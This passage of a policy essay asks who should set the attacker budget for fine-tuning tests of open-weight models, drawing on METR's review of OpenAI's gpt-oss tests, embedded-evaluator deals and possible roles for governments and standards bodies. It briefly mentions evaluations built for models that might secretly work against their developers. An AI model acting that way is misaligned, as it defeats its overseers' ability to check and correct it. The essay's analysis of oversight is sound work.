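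The framework from Tse and colleagues is an example of a developer helping to write the rules. Three of its eight contributors work for the developer, Z.AI, and the other five work for Concordia AI. The resulting standard is not lenient, but it gives no figure for its well-resourced attacker, so Z.AI can still decide for itself how much testing is enough. Its example of a staged release is Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3.

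### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

The gpt-oss release gives the best evidence of how much outsiders can change. Before OpenAI ran its fine-tuning tests on the model, METR and other reviewers read an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues. The reviewers also received transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini and a description of the training data, and they met the researchers to ask questions. METR reviewed the method but did no fine-tuning itself.

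METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on further tests, one on safeguards and three requests for information. METR classed six of the 17 as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, but METR's table shows eight adopted, probably because METR counts one request as partly met.

| Urgent request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA test more thoroughly | Fixed faults that had inflated scores, and retested all models |
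| Fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols with errors inserted by o3 |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change with more compute per question | Published this for one test |
| State the compute, machine-learning expertise and data available to low-resource attackers | Described its assumed attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published scores after anti-refusal training alone |
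| Give clear criteria for the High threshold | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

Several of these changes improved the tests. OpenAI considered o3 close to High, and the model had already beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests. An inflated score on the fourth, ProtocolQA, could have decided the result.

The reviewers had much less influence over the budget. METR had asked about low-resource attackers, but the attacker in Wallace and colleagues' paper has a seven-figure compute budget. METR still counted the request as implemented. Readers learned which attacker OpenAI had chosen, but not what someone with $10,000 could do.

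OpenAI also did not ask METR whether a richer attacker would be a problem. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the weights for others to develop further. The review therefore excluded the honest fine-tuner described earlier, whose work a weak attacker could download. METR could improve the tests for the attacker OpenAI had chosen but had no mandate to dispute that choice.

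OpenAI narrowed the review further by accepting only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. That was enough time to spend a seven-figure sum on GPUs, but not to recruit virologists to write a large new dataset or to run a laboratory trial with novices.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of the criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Without knowing the threshold, an outsider can't work out the break-even budget, even with a perfect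 record of how the scores rose.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, in June, it again worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

### The outside evaluator

An outside evaluator can apply one standard to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot examined misaligned agents rather than attackers, but an evaluator in that position could also ask the four competitors what budget they assume an attacker has, and notice if one company's figure is a tenth of the others'.

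Evaluators have less money than the attackers they may need to imitate. METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. A $1 million fine-tuning test would use a fifth of that, and a test at the top of OpenAI's seven-figure range would cost almost twice the full $5 million. In practice, the developer would have to supply the compute. METR already accepts free model access and tokens from AI companies.

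An evaluator that insists on a high budget may create more work for itself and gain a reputation for caution, but it may lose its access if it insists too often. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues bluntly that METR is not independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

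Anthropic has rules against some of these conflicts. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers must not have family or romantic relationships with anyone there. Reviewers also should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, so the rules don't fully address Gyges's concern.

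### What the 2026 access deals add

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact sensitive findings.

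Those redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. If the same terms covered a fine-tuning test, readers might learn that METR considered the budget adequate without learning what it was.

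OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

The terms for Apollo Research, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), leave more room for criticism than METR had in 2025. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and the evaluators may explain how the redactions affect their conclusions. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the evaluators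 can say so.

Critics still consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

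The larger limitation for fine-tuning budgets is that none of the announced projects covers what an outsider could do by retraining published weights. OpenAI's first assessments concern the alignment of its models, and its safeguards, during training and internal use. OpenAI also set the agenda by publishing four areas and seven principles for outside assessors two months earlier, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

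### The government institute

Governments have information that companies can't collect. Police and intelligence agencies may know which groups have looked for pathogens, how much money they had and whether they could recruit a biologist. A government institute that tests AI models could combine this information with technical knowledge, but it would still need the developer's help to learn which training methods work best on a particular model.

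The main difficulty is secrecy. An institute might tell developers to assume $500,000 and refuse to explain why, and nobody outside could tell whether the figure came from intelligence or from lobbying. Officials have a motive to set a high budget, which protects them from blame after an attack, but also a motive to set a low one, which helps the national AI industry release its models.

Sharing the evidence with a few outsiders would help. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its own information. Only the researchers directly involved can access the most restricted information, and they use code names. State secrets would also require security clearances, but the example suggests that an evaluator could check a government's reasoning without publishing it.

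Even the best intelligence may be a poor guide to how much fine-tuning an attacker could do, because it mostly covers what groups have done or tried to do. Probably very few have tried to fine-tune a model for a biological attack. An agency might know that a group has $200,000 but not whether anyone in it could run a training job.

### The standards body

A standards body is good at turning a general description into a procedure that different testers can repeat. It could write a scheme for fine-tuning like the European one for rating attacks on hardware, and update the GPU-hour budget each year as prices fall.

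A standards body would have to get information about attackers from governments and information about training from developers. Because a voluntary standard is useless if nobody adopts it, the body has a reason to choose a budget that its members can easily test, or to avoid giving a figure. Companies can often spare more people for committee work than universities or charities can, which strengthens this incentive. Reaching agreement is also slow, and a standard that takes three years could be out of date when it is published.

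### The legislature

Legislators have the least technical knowledge of the five, but they have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Whether a small chance of a pandemic is worth the research benefits of open weights is a political question as well as a technical one. A law also binds companies that would ignore a voluntary standard.

A politician could favor a high budget to look tough on dangerous AI, or a low one to protect local companies and the start-ups that build on open-weight models. A fixed sum in a statute quickly becomes outdated, so a legislature would do better to require every developer to state and justify a budget, and to let an agency set and revise the minimum.

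National laws are also weak for open-weight models, because a developer in a country with a $50,000 minimum could publish a model that people in a country with a $5 million minimum could download the same day. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

### Dividing the work

No single candidate has both the knowledge and the independence to set the budget alone, but several could set it together. The entries below are invented.

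| Task | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the attackers | Government institute | Five people, including a biologist and an engineer, with $500,000 and six months |
| Turn the description into a budget | Standards body | 100,000 GPU-hours, 2,000 expert-checked examples, 50 training runs |
| Test the model | Developer | Scores after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Check the work | Outside evaluator | Reads the logs, repeats a run and tries to beat the best score |

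At $3 per GPU-hour, the compute would cost $300,000 and leave the group $200,000 for everything else. If the same money bought 1.4 times as much compute a year later, the standards body would raise the figure from 100,000 to 140,000 GPU-hours without waiting for a new description of the attackers.

The best objection is that nobody would be responsible for the result. After an attack, the government could blame the standard, the standards body could blame the intelligence it was given, and the developer could say that it had followed the rules. Speed is less of a problem, because governments and standards bodies could do their part once a year for all developers. Only the testing and checking would have to fit between the end of training and the release.

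In a simpler arrangement, the developer proposes a budget and an outside evaluator has to agree to it before testing starts. Developers and evaluators could adopt this now, since it needs no new institution or law. But the evaluator may accept a budget it considers too low if the developer can choose another evaluator next time.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which outsiders try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo Research designed this approach for models that might secretly work against their developers, but it would suit fine-tuning well. "An attacker with $1 million cannot bring this model to the threshold" is a claim that a good test team could disprove. But a developer could protect itself by claiming very little, such as that an attacker with $10,000 would fail, so someone else would have to set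 a minimum claim.

Because there are few evaluators, outside checks also have to go where they matter most. Tse and colleagues would reserve third-party audits and the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. Models at about the same level would need standardised tests, and weaker ones would need less. This saves effort, but it makes scrutiny depend on how a model compares with the best closed models, which keep improving. A model well behind them could still help with a biological weapon.

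Until governments and standards bodies are ready to set the budget, an agreement between developer and evaluator seems the most practical of these arrangements, with two changes from the gpt-oss review. The evaluator should be able to challenge the choice of attacker, including a decision to exclude groups that might publish a retrained model. It should also be free to say publicly that the developer refused to change the budget. This right is plausible because OpenAI has already agreed that Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work.

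### Publishing the budget before the tests

Whoever sets the budget, fixing it before anyone sees the results removes the easiest way to manipulate them. METR discusses the same issue for risk thresholds, which it says a developer would ideally publish and not change for each new model. That becomes difficult when new tests replace old ones, so METR suggests, as a compromise, that the developer regularly update the thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before using them.

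A budget should be easier to fix in advance than a set of tests, because it describes attackers, who don't change when a developer finishes a new model. But the developer also has to fix the threshold and the safety margin in advance. Suppose it announces a budget of $500,000, with no separate safety margin, for the model in the worked example. At a threshold of 60, the break-even budget is $316,000, so the model fails. If the developer then raises the threshold to 61, the break-even budget rises to about $562,000 and the model passes.

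The objection to publishing the budget early is that it makes the assessment rigid. A much better fine-tuning method might appear a week before the tests, or an intelligence agency might learn of a better-funded group of attackers. Developers could handle this by recording any change to the budget, and the reason for it, before they see the scores. They could also make increases themselves but let an outside reviewer decide on any decrease.

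Setting the figure in advance would also make compliance much easier to check. Anthropic plans to have a third party review about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Such a reviewer can more easily confirm that a team spent 100,000 GPU-hours than that it matched a "realistic" attacker.

### Does publication help attackers?

How much a published budget helps an attacker depends on what the developer discloses. Wallace and colleagues considered the risk that their paper would teach people how to fine-tune a model for harm, but decided that the benefits of openness were greater because they gave only high-level details and did not release the fine-tuned weights. Describing a budget only as "seven figures" helps an attacker even less, since it reveals nothing about data or methods.

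A measured break-even budget is more sensitive. If a developer reports that $316,000 is enough to make a published model dangerous, a group with $400,000 learns that it can afford the project, though the same figure might discourage a group with $20,000. The developer could avoid most of the problem by publishing only that the break-even budget exceeds the required minimum and giving the exact figure to reviewers. Only reviewers should see the training data, grading methods and settings of successful runs, because these would save an attacker real work.

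Reporting the test budget as a share of training compute can also expose commercial secrets. If a developer says that its $1 million test used 0.5 percent of the model's training compute, competitors can work out that training cost about $200 million. Anthropic doesn't let its outside reviewers disclose a model's cost or size, so they could not publish such a percentage. They might still be able to publish the dollar budget, which reveals nothing about the original training.

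A government that publishes a profile of likely attackers could reveal what its agencies know, or let a group learn that the agencies haven't noticed it. The government could instead combine several groups into one invented attacker and round the numbers up. Developers would then test against a somewhat stronger attacker than the evidence requires, and the public could see the budget without seeing the intelligence behind it.
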